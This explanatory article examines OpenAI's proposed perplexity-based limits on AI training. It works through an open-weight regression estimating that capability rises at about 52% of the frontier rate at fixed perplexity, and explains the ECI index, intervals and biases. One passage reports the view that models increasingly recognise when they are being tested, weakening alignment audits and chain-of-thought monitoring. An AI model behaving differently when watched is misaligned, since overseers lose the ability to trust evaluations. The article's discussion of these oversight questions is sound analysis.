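# Capability gains at fixed perplexity in open-weight models, and what they imply for OpenAI's proposed limit

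## What did OpenAI propose, and which objection does the analysis test?

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity. Critics objected that models held at one perplexity would keep improving by other means. Vladimir Ivanov tested this objection in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using 19 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among these models, capability at a fixed perplexity does rise, at an estimated 52% of the rate at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%).

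Ivanov published the estimate on the forum LessWrong on 30 November, eight days after Pachocki's essay. The post is short, and readers need some knowledge of how developers build these models to follow it.

### From base model to reasoning model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a large amount of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant, because it may answer a question or may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Pachocki told *Nature*, in an interview reported by The Decoder, that a model builds a "world model" during pretraining, a kind of internal map of reality.

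Post-training is all the training done after the base model is trained. It includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Mathematics and programming suit RL because a computer can often check the result. A reasoning model has learned in post-training to write out a long chain of intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it answers. Each step uses computation when the model is run, called inference compute to distinguish it from the computation used in training.

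So a developer can still get better results from a finished base model by training it further or letting it work longer on each question. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets the model access that knowledge, and the "harness", the software around the model, lets it apply what it knows. How accurate this description is matters a good deal for Pachocki's proposal.

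Open-weight models are models whose developers publish the parameters. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the parameters of their leading models. Perplexity depends on the exact probabilities that a base model gives to each token, so outsiders can compute it only if they can run the base model. Ivanov could measure open-weight models directly. For closed models, outsiders depend on what the developer releases, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that labs rarely share this kind of data.

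### Log-perplexity

Take a text of N tokens that the model has never seen. Go through it in order, and at each position note the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next. Then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the text has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.25. The negative logarithms are 0.69 and 1.39, and their average, 1.04, is the log-perplexity. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score zero, though no model will get there on real text, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

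Perplexity is e raised to this average, here about 2.83. The model's uncertainty is roughly that of a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is also called cross-entropy or pretraining loss, and writers on the proposal use these terms interchangeably.

Pachocki often speaks of compression where others speak of prediction. Claude Shannon proved that the two are equivalent, since a token the model gives probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits. In the example, the first token takes one bit and the second takes two, for a total of three. A model that predicts better needs fewer bits for the same text. Dividing log-perplexity by 0.69 converts it to bits per token.

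Log-perplexity depends on the text being predicted, since computer code, for example, is more predictable than conversation. It also depends on how the model splits text into tokens. If another model split the second token of the example in two and needed the same three bits overall, it would average one bit per token and score 0.69 instead of 1.04, without predicting the text any better. The LessWrong user Davidmanheim (2026) raised this problem in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, on the day of Pachocki's essay. He wrote that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would make them look closer to any limit than they are. Boaz Barak and others replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and Ivanov makes such an adjustment in his analysis.

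Perplexity is also less closely tied to ability than its defenders sometimes imply. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) argues mathematically that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because the score depends on confidence as well as accuracy. Raschka notes that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction and does not directly measure success at a task, though he finds it "fascinating" how well it correlates with perceived real-world performance.

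### Pachocki's argument

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) starts from that correlation and gives a reason for it. He thinks modern AI techniques are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data, even though from afar each technique may look aimed at a particular ability. If he is right, people could anticipate what AI will be able to do next by watching how fast the compressors improve.

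To make that possible, he published OpenAI's own numbers. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, they cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, and OpenAI measured them on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, held out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the values the essay picks out. The last two columns below are simple conversions of those values.

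| Point on the scale | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | 1.31 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% | 1.10 |
| Window where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 50 to 51% | 1.01 to 0.98 |

("Typical" means the geometric mean, which is what an average of logarithms yields.)

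The steps look small relative to the capabilities that came with them. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the sequence as fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, then results on open problems in mathematics. The steps are probably small partly because much of any program is easy to predict. Even a weak model predicts closing brackets and repeated variable names with almost no loss, so later gains have to come from the harder tokens, which are a minority.

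Seeing the correspondence in hindsight doesn't mean anyone can forecast with it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point of the scale. Pachocki extrapolated his window of 0.68 to 0.70 from recent progress, and he writes that he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them today.

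Pachocki is raising the matter now because of the pace of progress. OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen much faster since early 2026 than before, and he wrote that AI could help bring about fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). Capabilities might then improve faster than the methods for monitoring them. He also expects the main current methods of auditing a model's alignment to work less well as models improve, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

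A limit on perplexity has an advantage over the more familiar limit on computing power. Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation, so models can keep improving under a fixed compute limit. A perplexity limit accounts for these gains, whether people or AI systems find them, because it applies to the resulting base model.

### What exactly he proposed

Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until researchers had made a specified advance in understanding and monitoring how AI systems behave, such as developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is about to misbehave. Other limits would follow the first, each with its own condition. Separately, he wants developers to agree, by the time anyone first uses such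 models, on how to evaluate them, on transparency, and on how to attack one another's safety cases (the written arguments that a system is safe to use).

Pachocki's essay gives no number for the first limit and no date, as Stanciuc points out. Pachocki offers the window of 0.68 to 0.70 as a forecast of where new abilities will appear, not as the limit. He also doesn't name a body to judge whether a developer has met the condition, or specify what the "other measurements" would be. Barak and others told Davidmanheim that this was not yet a specific proposal, which seems fair.

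Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, followed on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*, which asks for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", but again set no first limit and name nobody to check compliance.

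Pachocki is open about the weaknesses of the metric. The essay names four, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list as follows:

- it is difficult to compare perplexity across labs;
- the number is detached from evaluations that people could act on;
- it does not account for advances outside pretraining;
- nobody knows its floor.

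According to overfeed.news' summary, he also grants that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce the perplexity a model achieves. This concession is significant because a developer can teach a model to use a chain of thought very well without changing the base model's log-perplexity at all. Log-perplexity measures the probabilities that a base model gives to text somebody else wrote, whereas a chain of thought is text the model writes on the way to an answer.

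### The objection

Ivanov calls the objection common and links to a version by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the publication and calls the measure "highly useful", but the first problem he lists is that perplexity "only measures pretraining, so it is missing at least half the picture". Kaplan, in a reply that published Anthropic's own loss curve, agrees that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage. A developer under a perplexity cap could therefore stop improving its base models and carry on with everything else. Its models would keep getting more capable without any change in the agreed measure.

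Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's own figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. If he is right, a cap set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have held back little of that progress.

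Commenting on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman asked whether OpenAI was suggesting that developers allow all post-training, and Davidmanheim answered that a limit on pretraining alone is "fundamentally insufficient". Larsen and colleagues, who favour the proposal on balance, find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could then probably build even smarter ones despite the cap.

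Pachocki could reply using his own account of where ability originates. If post-training only harnesses abilities the model gained in pretraining, then a frozen base model has a limited stock of ability to draw out, and gains under a cap would continue for a while and then dwindle. The definition of perplexity guarantees that the metric does not reflect post-training, but it does not settle who is right. How much capability post-training adds, and for how long, has to be measured.

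Ivanov's analysis provides a first measurement. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from results on many benchmarks. The analysis estimates how fast ECI rises each year among reasoning models whose base models have equal log-perplexity, then divides that rate by the rate at which the best open-weight models have improved. A result near zero would mean that perplexity captures nearly all of the progress and the objection is weak, while a result near 100% would mean that a cap would hardly have slowed progress. The estimate is 52%, and even the low end of its interval, 35%, is too high to dismiss the objection.

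Ivanov considers a limit based only on perplexity, in which developers agree on a lower bound for the log-perplexity of their base models but stay free to do as they like in post-training and with inference compute. Larsen and colleagues analyse a similar limit, in which developers train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" allows for a broader limit, and one that also tracked capability after post-training might catch part of what a perplexity cap alone misses. The 52% therefore gives an idea of how much the unspecified measurements would have to cover, but doesn't refute Pachocki's proposal.

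Ivanov leaves aside whether a lab could artificially raise its model's perplexity to stay within a limit. He is unsure whether the trend holds for closed models, especially under a cap, when labs could improve their models only through post-training and inference compute and would presumably put far more effort into both.

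## How was the figure of 52% obtained?

The 52% is 6.9 divided by 13.3. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rise by an estimated 6.9 points a year at fixed perplexity, and by an estimated 13.3 points a year at the open-weight frontier. To estimate the first rate, Ivanov needed a release date, an ECI score and a log-perplexity for each model. The dates and scores were public, but he had to measure the log-perplexities by running the base models.

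### The models and the texts

Ivanov took every reasoning model that had both an ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not fit on his machine. The base model requirement excluded models whose developers published only the finished version. That left 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

The estimate depends on comparing models that were released at different times but have the same log-perplexity. The range of sizes in the sample makes these comparisons possible, because a small model from 2026 can predict text as well as a much larger one from 2025. If every lab had released one model a year, each larger and better at prediction than the last, log-perplexity would have fallen in step with release date, and no statistical method could have separated the effect of better base models from the effect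 of everything else that improved over the same months.

He measured log-perplexity on nine datasets, grouped into three mixes of three: web text, code, and miscellaneous pretraining data. All of the text is newer than every model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. A model trained on a page can partly recite it, which would make its log-perplexity on that page lower than its general skill at prediction warrants. Using only recent text largely removes this problem.

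The three mixes also let Ivanov respond to a criticism of OpenAI's figures. OpenAI measured log-perplexity on code, and the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that developers have trained recent models with more focus on code than earlier ones. Part of the fall in OpenAI's curve could therefore reflect this change in training data rather than a general improvement in prediction.

If this effect were strong among open-weight models, recent models would have improved more on the code mix than on the web-text mix. An analysis based on code would then attribute more of the rise in capability to better prediction, and the gain at fixed perplexity would look smaller. Ivanov found that the log-perplexities on the three mixes correlate strongly and that the choice of mix hardly changes the headline result, so he concludes that Ord's objection doesn't matter much.

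That is a good answer for the open-weight estimate. It is a less direct defence of OpenAI's plot, because OpenAI used text from only its own codebase. That text is closer to one of Ivanov's individual datasets than to a mix of three, and he reports that results on individual datasets do not always correlate as strongly as results on the mixes.

### Log-perplexity per byte

Because the 19 models do not all split text into tokens in the same way, their losses per token are not comparable. The standard remedy is to divide the total loss by something that is the same for every model, usually the number of bytes. (A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and an ordinary English letter takes up one.)

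loss per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / number of bytes

Take two invented models and a text of 1,000 bytes.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 320 |
| Loss per token | 1.80 | 1.50 |
| Total loss | 450 | 480 |
| Loss per byte | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Model B predicts the text slightly worse, because its total loss is higher, even though its loss per token is clearly lower. Under a limit stated per token, B's developer would have to stop first, despite having the weaker base model.

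Davidmanheim puts Anthropic in B's position relative to OpenAI. He accepts that Pachocki's wording leaves room for a correction, but thinks a good-faith proposal would not leave the other side to explain why the rule needs one.

Ivanov's normalised values cannot be compared with the ones OpenAI published, because the two sets come from different text. The estimate is still possible because it needs only a consistent measure within the sample.

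### How ECI puts different benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, and most are informative only for a while. At first, nearly every model scores close to zero. Within a few years, sometimes within months, the leading models all score close to the maximum, and the test no longer distinguishes between them. Developers and evaluators also run different models on different tests. Measuring progress over several years therefore requires combining results from many benchmarks, though any given model has not been tested on most of them.

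Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind ECI. They assume that each model m has a single capability, C, and that each benchmark b has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability, and it reflects how widely the questions vary in difficulty.

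On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1 per point, a model at 140 would score 27%, one at 150 would score 50%, and one at 160 would score 73%. Going from 180 to 190 would add only about three percentage points. The benchmark separates models well only near its difficulty, so the index needs benchmarks at many levels of difficulty.

Tests can be compared through models that have scores on more than one. Suppose one model has only a score on an easy test and another only a score on a hard one. If a third model has scores on both, they give a rough idea of how much the tests differ in difficulty, and the first two models can then go on the same scale. The real data overlap much more than this. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and dropped any model with results on three benchmarks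 or fewer. They then used least squares to fit all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so that the predicted scores come as close as possible to the recorded ones, with a small penalty on extreme values.

The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change its predictions. Stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match doesn't change them either. Someone therefore has to choose a zero point and a unit. The paper's scale uses WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to set both. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models score 1.81 and 2.65 on the paper's scale, so one of the paper's units equals about 24 ECI points.

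These choices don't affect the 52%. If Epoch doubled the size of its unit, both of Ivanov's yearly rates would halve and their ratio would stay the same. Relating ECI to release dates is not circular, because the index is fitted without using models' release dates or training compute.

Reducing ability to one number loses some information. Ho and colleagues compared their formula's predicted scores with the actual scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the average R² (the share of the variation that the prediction accounts for) was 0.81. Claude models tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A highly specialised model can have a low ECI score and still be excellent in its own field. The index is a fair summary of benchmark performance, tilted towards mathematics and reasoning, and Ivanov's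 estimate is of progress in that sense.

### What a gap in points amounts to

An ECI score means little by itself, but in principle equal gaps represent equal progress anywhere on the scale, so going from 100 to 110 is as impressive as going from 140 to 150. It is therefore reasonable to describe progress in points per year.

In the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) scored 139.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) scored 146.5. The gap of 6.8 points is almost exactly the yearly gain that Ivanov finds at fixed perplexity. His yearly gain for the open-weight frontier, 13.3 points, is about the gap between OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6) and GPT-5 (150.0).

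Comparisons like these can go out of date because Epoch AI refits every score when new results arrive. In a late 2025 analysis, Epoch described a 7-point gap as similar to the one between o3 and GPT-5. In the September 2026 scores, those two models are 3 points apart.

Gains on the ECI scale can also be expressed as changes in time horizon. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. When Epoch launched ECI, a gain of 5 points was associated with roughly a doubling of this time horizon. If that relation still held, 6.9 points a year would multiply the time horizon by about 2.6 each year, and 13.3 points would multiply it by about 6.3. The two rates then look much further apart than 52% might suggest, because a model that improves half as fast in points takes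 twice as long to reach each doubling, and the gap in task length widens every year.

### The regression

With the three quantities in hand, Ivanov fitted the equation

ECI = a + b × log-perplexity + g × release date

Log-perplexity is that of the base model, while the release date and ECI score are those of the reasoning model the developer made from it. The constant a only sets the level. The coefficient b is the change in ECI for each unit of log-perplexity among models from the same date, and it should be negative because lower perplexity is better. The coefficient g is the fixed-perplexity trend. If two reasoning models have base models with equal log-perplexity and one is released a year after the other, the equation predicts that the later one will score g points higher.

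Three invented models are enough to show how the two effects come apart.

| Invented model | Release date | Log-perplexity per byte | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | January 2025 | 0.50 | 140 |
| Small model | January 2026 | 0.50 | 147 |
| New large model | January 2026 | 0.40 | 153 |

The first two models have the same log-perplexity and are a year apart, so the 7-point difference between them gives g. The small model and the new large model came out at the same time, so the 6-point difference between them must come from the difference of 0.10 in log-perplexity, which makes b −60. The frontier rose from 140 to 153, and 7 of those 13 points, or 54%, would have come even if base models had not improved.

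The 19 real models don't fit the equation exactly, so the regression uses the values of a, b and g that minimize the total squared error of its predictions. R² is 0.90, meaning that a model's release date and its base model's log-perplexity together account for 90% of the variation in ECI across the sample, even though the equation leaves out who made the model, how large it is and how the developer post-trained it. Perplexity and date are therefore good predictors within this group, but this doesn't show that either one causes the rise in ECI.

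The estimate of g is 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The estimate is more than six standard errors from zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the rise. Over the 18 months of the sample, this rate adds up to a little over 10 points.

The coefficient is less clear-cut than its name suggests, because it includes anything that raised scores over time without showing up in the base model's log-perplexity. That covers better reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought, but it would also cover any improvement in base models that log-perplexity misses. The equation also assumes that a year adds the same number of points to a small model's score as to a large one's.

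Ho and colleagues had earlier asked a similar question about how fast capability would rise if training compute, the amount of computation used to build a model, stayed fixed. They were also concerned about separating two effects, because compute had grown as methods improved. They first estimated the effect of compute within three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family share a training recipe but differ in size. They then subtracted this effect from the progress of frontier models, which left about 0.3 of their units a year, or roughly 7 ECI points, with a range from about 2 to 12.

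The closeness to Ivanov's 6.9 is probably a coincidence, since a developer can still improve its base models while holding compute fixed, and the results differ a good deal between Llama families. Ivanov's approach still suggests a useful check, which is to estimate b from base models that share a recipe and differ only in size. That estimate would not depend on release dates.

### The frontier trend

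The second rate, used as the denominator, comes from a method Epoch AI devised. Epoch selects each model that had the highest ECI score of any model on the day it came out, and fits a straight line through those models. It then repeats the fit on 500 resampled versions of the ECI scores and takes the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the slopes as a 90% interval. Ivanov also gives his own frontier estimate with a 90% interval.

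Epoch draws separate lines for reasoning models and for the models before them because of the results in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). That study fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of the data and checked their predictions against the later part. On three of the four measures, including ECI, two separate straight lines predicted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as their predecessors. On the fourth, which is based on the unusual machine-learning test WeirdML, a single line was enough. With data up to 1 September 2026, the rates are 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

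All 19 of Ivanov's models are reasoning models, so he compares them with the reasoning-era trend alone. This is the right choice, because a trend that included the slower years before that era would be flatter and would make the gain at fixed perplexity look like a larger share of progress.

Several estimates of the frontier's speed are in circulation, and they differ because the models and the methods do.

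| Estimate | Models behind it | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models up to late 2025 | about 13 (converted from 0.55 of their units) |
| Epoch AI, line with one bend | Frontier models from April 2024 to December 2025 | 15.5 |
| Epoch AI, reasoning models only | Frontier models from September 2024 to June 2026 | 14 |
| Epoch AI's trend as Ivanov cites it | Frontier models | 16.6 |
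| Ivanov | Open-weight models of the reasoning era | 13.3 (90% interval 11.6 to 14.9) |

The increase from 14 to 16.6 probably comes from the newest models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 169 for GPT-6 Astra and 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November. The best score in the September data was 162.5. Adding Fable 5.2 alone to the 13 models in Epoch's September fit would raise the slope to about 15.6.

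Epoch also changed its statistical method that month. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents the change as a way to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average, according to Bogaart and colleagues, so it is unlikely to explain much of the difference.

The open-weight figure also seems to depend on which scores are included. In Epoch's September data, the open-weight record rises from 139.7 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to 157.3 for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in July 2026. That is 17.6 points in about 18 months, or just under 12 points a year. A straight line through the record-holders between them is flatter still, at around 10 points a year, because Kimi K3 beat the previous open-weight record by more than 5 points.

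Ivanov's 13.3 is higher, presumably because he used later scores or a somewhat different list of models. Replacing 13.3 with 10 gives 69%, but that isn't necessarily the correct ratio, because different scores would also shift the regression and might lower the numerator too. Still, a single strong release at the end of a short series can clearly move the frontier trend by a point or two.

### The division and its interval

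The division itself is short:

6.9 / 13.3 = 0.52

If the equation also describes the models at the open-weight frontier, the other 6.4 points a year come from base models getting better at predicting text.

The open-weight trend is a fairer divisor than Epoch's 16.6, because the gains at fixed perplexity were also measured on open-weight models, from the same developers under similar constraints. Epoch's figure describes the progress of the best models of any kind, most of which are closed. Dividing by it would give 42%.

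Both rates are uncertain, and so is their ratio. A rough calculation shows where the published interval of 35 to 75% comes from. The 95% interval for g extends 2.1 points to either side. Dividing by 1.96, the number of standard errors in half of a 95% interval, gives a standard error of 1.07, or 15.5% of 6.9. The frontier trend has a 90% interval that extends about 1.65 points to either side, for which the divisor is 1.645. Its standard error is therefore 1.00, or 7.5% of 13.3. If the two errors are independent, the relative error of the ratio is approximately

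√(0.155² + 0.075²) = 0.173

The ratio of 52% therefore has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 again gives about 17.5 percentage points on either side, so the interval is roughly 34 to 69%.

The published interval has nearly the same lower bound but a higher upper bound. Some asymmetry is expected when dividing by an uncertain number. If the true frontier trend is 2 points lower than estimated, the ratio rises by about 9 percentage points, but if it is 2 points higher, the ratio falls by only about 7. Fieller's method, a standard formula for the ratio of two estimates, accounts for this and gives an interval of 35 to 71%.

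The small remaining difference at the top could arise because the two errors may not be independent, since both rates rest on ECI scores and probably on some of the same models. A resampling method can also give wider tails than the bell curve that these formulas assume. The published interval is still about what the two inputs imply. The error in g, which comes from the regression, accounts for roughly four fifths of the ratio's variance, so a larger sample of models would narrow the interval much more than a better estimate of the frontier.

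The interval covers only statistical error, on the assumption that the equation is the right one.

### Varying the analysis

Ivanov repeated the analysis with parts changed or removed (known in machine learning as ablation). Simple changes and switching between web text, code and miscellaneous data had little effect on the headline result. More drastic changes, such as keeping only one lab's models, could affect it more. In every case, 52% stayed within the error bars of the altered analysis.

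This is reassuring about the simple changes, but the one-lab result is weaker support than it may sound. A single lab contributes only some of the 19 models, and a regression with three coefficients on so few points will have wide error bars, which could include 52% and many other values. Looking within one lab is still appealing because it removes differences between labs in data and post-training. The analysis would be worth repeating when the labs have published more base models.

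Others can check most of the work. Ivanov, who did the analysis while at the research group Aether, has published the code but, for copyright reasons, not the text he collected from the web. Anyone who wants to repeat the measurements can ask him for the original data or run his scripts to collect the text again, though the scripts may not retrieve exactly the same text.

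## What could make the figure too high or too low?

The 52% figure is more likely to overstate than understate how much progress a perplexity cap would leave untouched. The two most serious problems are distillation from closed models and training aimed at benchmarks, and Ivanov's ablations address neither. Some smaller problems make the figure too high and others make it too low. Ivanov's post drew no comments on LessWrong in its first days, so most of these objections are inferences from his method rather than published criticisms.

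### Noise in the perplexity measurements

Log-perplexity on nine datasets only approximates how well a base model predicts text in general. Mowshowitz points out that different datasets and training regimens give different scores. One model may have trained on more of a particular kind of code, and another on more forum posts. These errors shrink the regression's estimate of b, the effect of log-perplexity, and because newer models tend to have lower log-perplexity, they inflate the estimate of g, the yearly gain at fixed perplexity.

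An example with eight invented models illustrates this. Their true b is −60 and their true g is 7 points a year, but half of the measurements are 0.025 too high and the other half are 0.025 too low.

| Release date | True log-perplexity | Measured log-perplexity | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 0.55 | 0.575 | 137 |
| January 2025 | 0.55 | 0.525 | 137 |
| January 2025 | 0.45 | 0.475 | 143 |
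| January 2025 | 0.45 | 0.425 | 143 |
| January 2026 | 0.45 | 0.475 | 150 |
| January 2026 | 0.45 | 0.425 | 150 |
| January 2026 | 0.35 | 0.375 | 156 |
| January 2026 | 0.35 | 0.325 | 156 |

A regression on the true values recovers both coefficients exactly. In the measured values, each year's models are more spread out in log-perplexity but not in ECI, so the fitted line is flatter and b is −48. Average log-perplexity still falls by 0.10 between the two years, but that fall now explains 4.8 points of the 13-point rise in average ECI instead of 6. That leaves 8.2 points for g, so the estimated share of the rise at fixed perplexity increases from 54% to 63%.

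In this example, errors make up 20% of the variation in measured log-perplexity among models of the same date. If Ivanov's data were that noisy, the true figure would be about 40% instead of 52%. With 10% it would be about 47%. (Both corrections assume that log-perplexity fell as fast across his sample as at the open-weight frontier.)

The real noise is probably smaller. Log-perplexities on Ivanov's three mixes correlate strongly, which would be unlikely if each mix had large errors of its own. The models also range from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters and differ so much that modest errors matter less. But the same headline result from all three mixes is weaker evidence than it seems that noise hasn't inflated g, because three equally noisy measures would inflate it by similar amounts.

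Ivanov could test for the bias with the numbers he already has. He could predict each model's log-perplexity on code from its log-perplexity on web text and its release date, then use the predicted values in the main regression. This technique, called instrumental variables, removes the bias from errors specific to one mix but not from errors all the mixes share.

Noise in the ECI scores is less of a worry, because random errors in the scores widen the interval around g without pushing g up or down. The errors can be large, though. In September, Epoch AI gave 90% intervals of 137.3 to 140.8 for DeepSeek-R1 and 138.5 to 147.9 for MiniMax-M2.7.

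### Fewer than 19 independent models

Labs often release several sizes of a model on the same day, all trained with the same recipe. If the recipe is unusually good, the whole family scores above the regression line. An ordinary regression treats each score as separate evidence about progress over time, although together they are closer to a single piece of evidence.

The standard formula for this effect multiplies the variance of g by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of models in a family that shares a release date and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With families of three and a correlation of 0.5, the variance doubles. The interval for g would then widen from 4.8–9.0 to roughly 3.9–9.9 points a year, and the rough calculation that gave a range of 34–69% for the ratio would give 28–76%.

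This problem makes the 52% figure less certain but doesn't bias it up or down. Ivanov doesn't say whether his interval accounts for it, and his one-lab ablation can't show how much independent information the full sample contains. Leaving out each lab in turn would be more informative because it would show whether the result depends on any single lab.

Models that share a base model have identical log-perplexities, so they add little information about b but make g easier to isolate. DeepSeek built both R1 (January 2025) and its May 2025 update on one base model. The update scored 142.0 to R1's 139.7, a gain of 2.3 points in about four months, or 6.4 points a year. Errors in measured perplexity can't affect that comparison. The rate is close to Ivanov's 6.9, but the two models' scores have overlapping intervals, and a single pair is weak evidence.

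Another pair of DeepSeek models suggests how uneven such gains may be. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model that did not fit on Ivanov's machine, scored 149.2 in April 2026, and an updated version scored 155.2 in August. If DeepSeek kept the same base model, as the name suggests, that is a rate of nearly 20 points a year. Including the April version would probably have lowered Ivanov's estimate a little, because it presumably has low log-perplexity, given its size, but scored below GLM-5.1, which came out two weeks earlier.

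### A numerator and a denominator from different models

The numerator, 6.9, describes models of all sizes, but the denominator, 13.3, comes only from models that set an open-weight record on release, and these are mostly large. Their ratio is the share of frontier progress that doesn't depend on perplexity only if frontier models gain at the same yearly rate as the rest of the sample.

One way to check the 52% would be to multiply b by the yearly fall in log-perplexity among the record-setters. The result should be about 6.4 points, the part of the frontier trend that g does not explain. If it were 9, for example, the two parts would add up to more than the whole trend, and the 52% would need correcting. Measuring perplexity on different text does not test this.

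The ratio also depends on which frontier rate is used. It falls to 42% with the 16.6 points a year that Ivanov cites for all frontier models, or to 49% with Epoch's September figure of 14 points a year. But it is uncertain whether open models improve more slowly than closed ones.

In the September scores, R1 was 3 points behind OpenAI's o1 in January 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap since January at 8 points, or four months. Kimi K3 narrowed the gap to about 5 points in July. A different approach suggests that open models are catching up faster. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, compared models from three periods on benchmarks typical of each. From each period to the next, the time open models took to match the first leading closed model fell by about half.

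If the open-weight frontier is advancing as fast as the closed one, 13.3 is too low and 52% is too high. The September scores instead give a slower open-weight trend, and so a higher ratio.

### The straight-line assumption

Ivanov's equation adds the same number of points each year at every level of perplexity. Better post-training could easily help strong base models more than weak ones, because strong ones have more knowledge and skill to build on. Suppose the weakest base models in the sample gained 5 points a year and the strongest gained 9. The regression might give an average of about 7, but the correct numerator for the frontier would be 9, which would make the figure 68%.

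There is some evidence of such a pattern in mathematics. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 7,000 versions of language models on six benchmarks. For each amount of pretraining compute, it estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, this score has kept rising, but among recent models it rose mainly at high levels of compute, with little sign of a general rise at lower levels. Base models trained with more compute usually have lower perplexity, so if other abilities follow the same pattern, 52% is too low for frontier models.

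The relationship between log-perplexity and capability may also be curved. Part of the loss on any text is unavoidable. If that part were 0.30 per byte, reducing the loss from 0.50 to 0.45 would remove a quarter of the avoidable loss, while reducing it from 0.40 to 0.35 would remove half. Equal reductions would then represent larger improvements as the loss falls.

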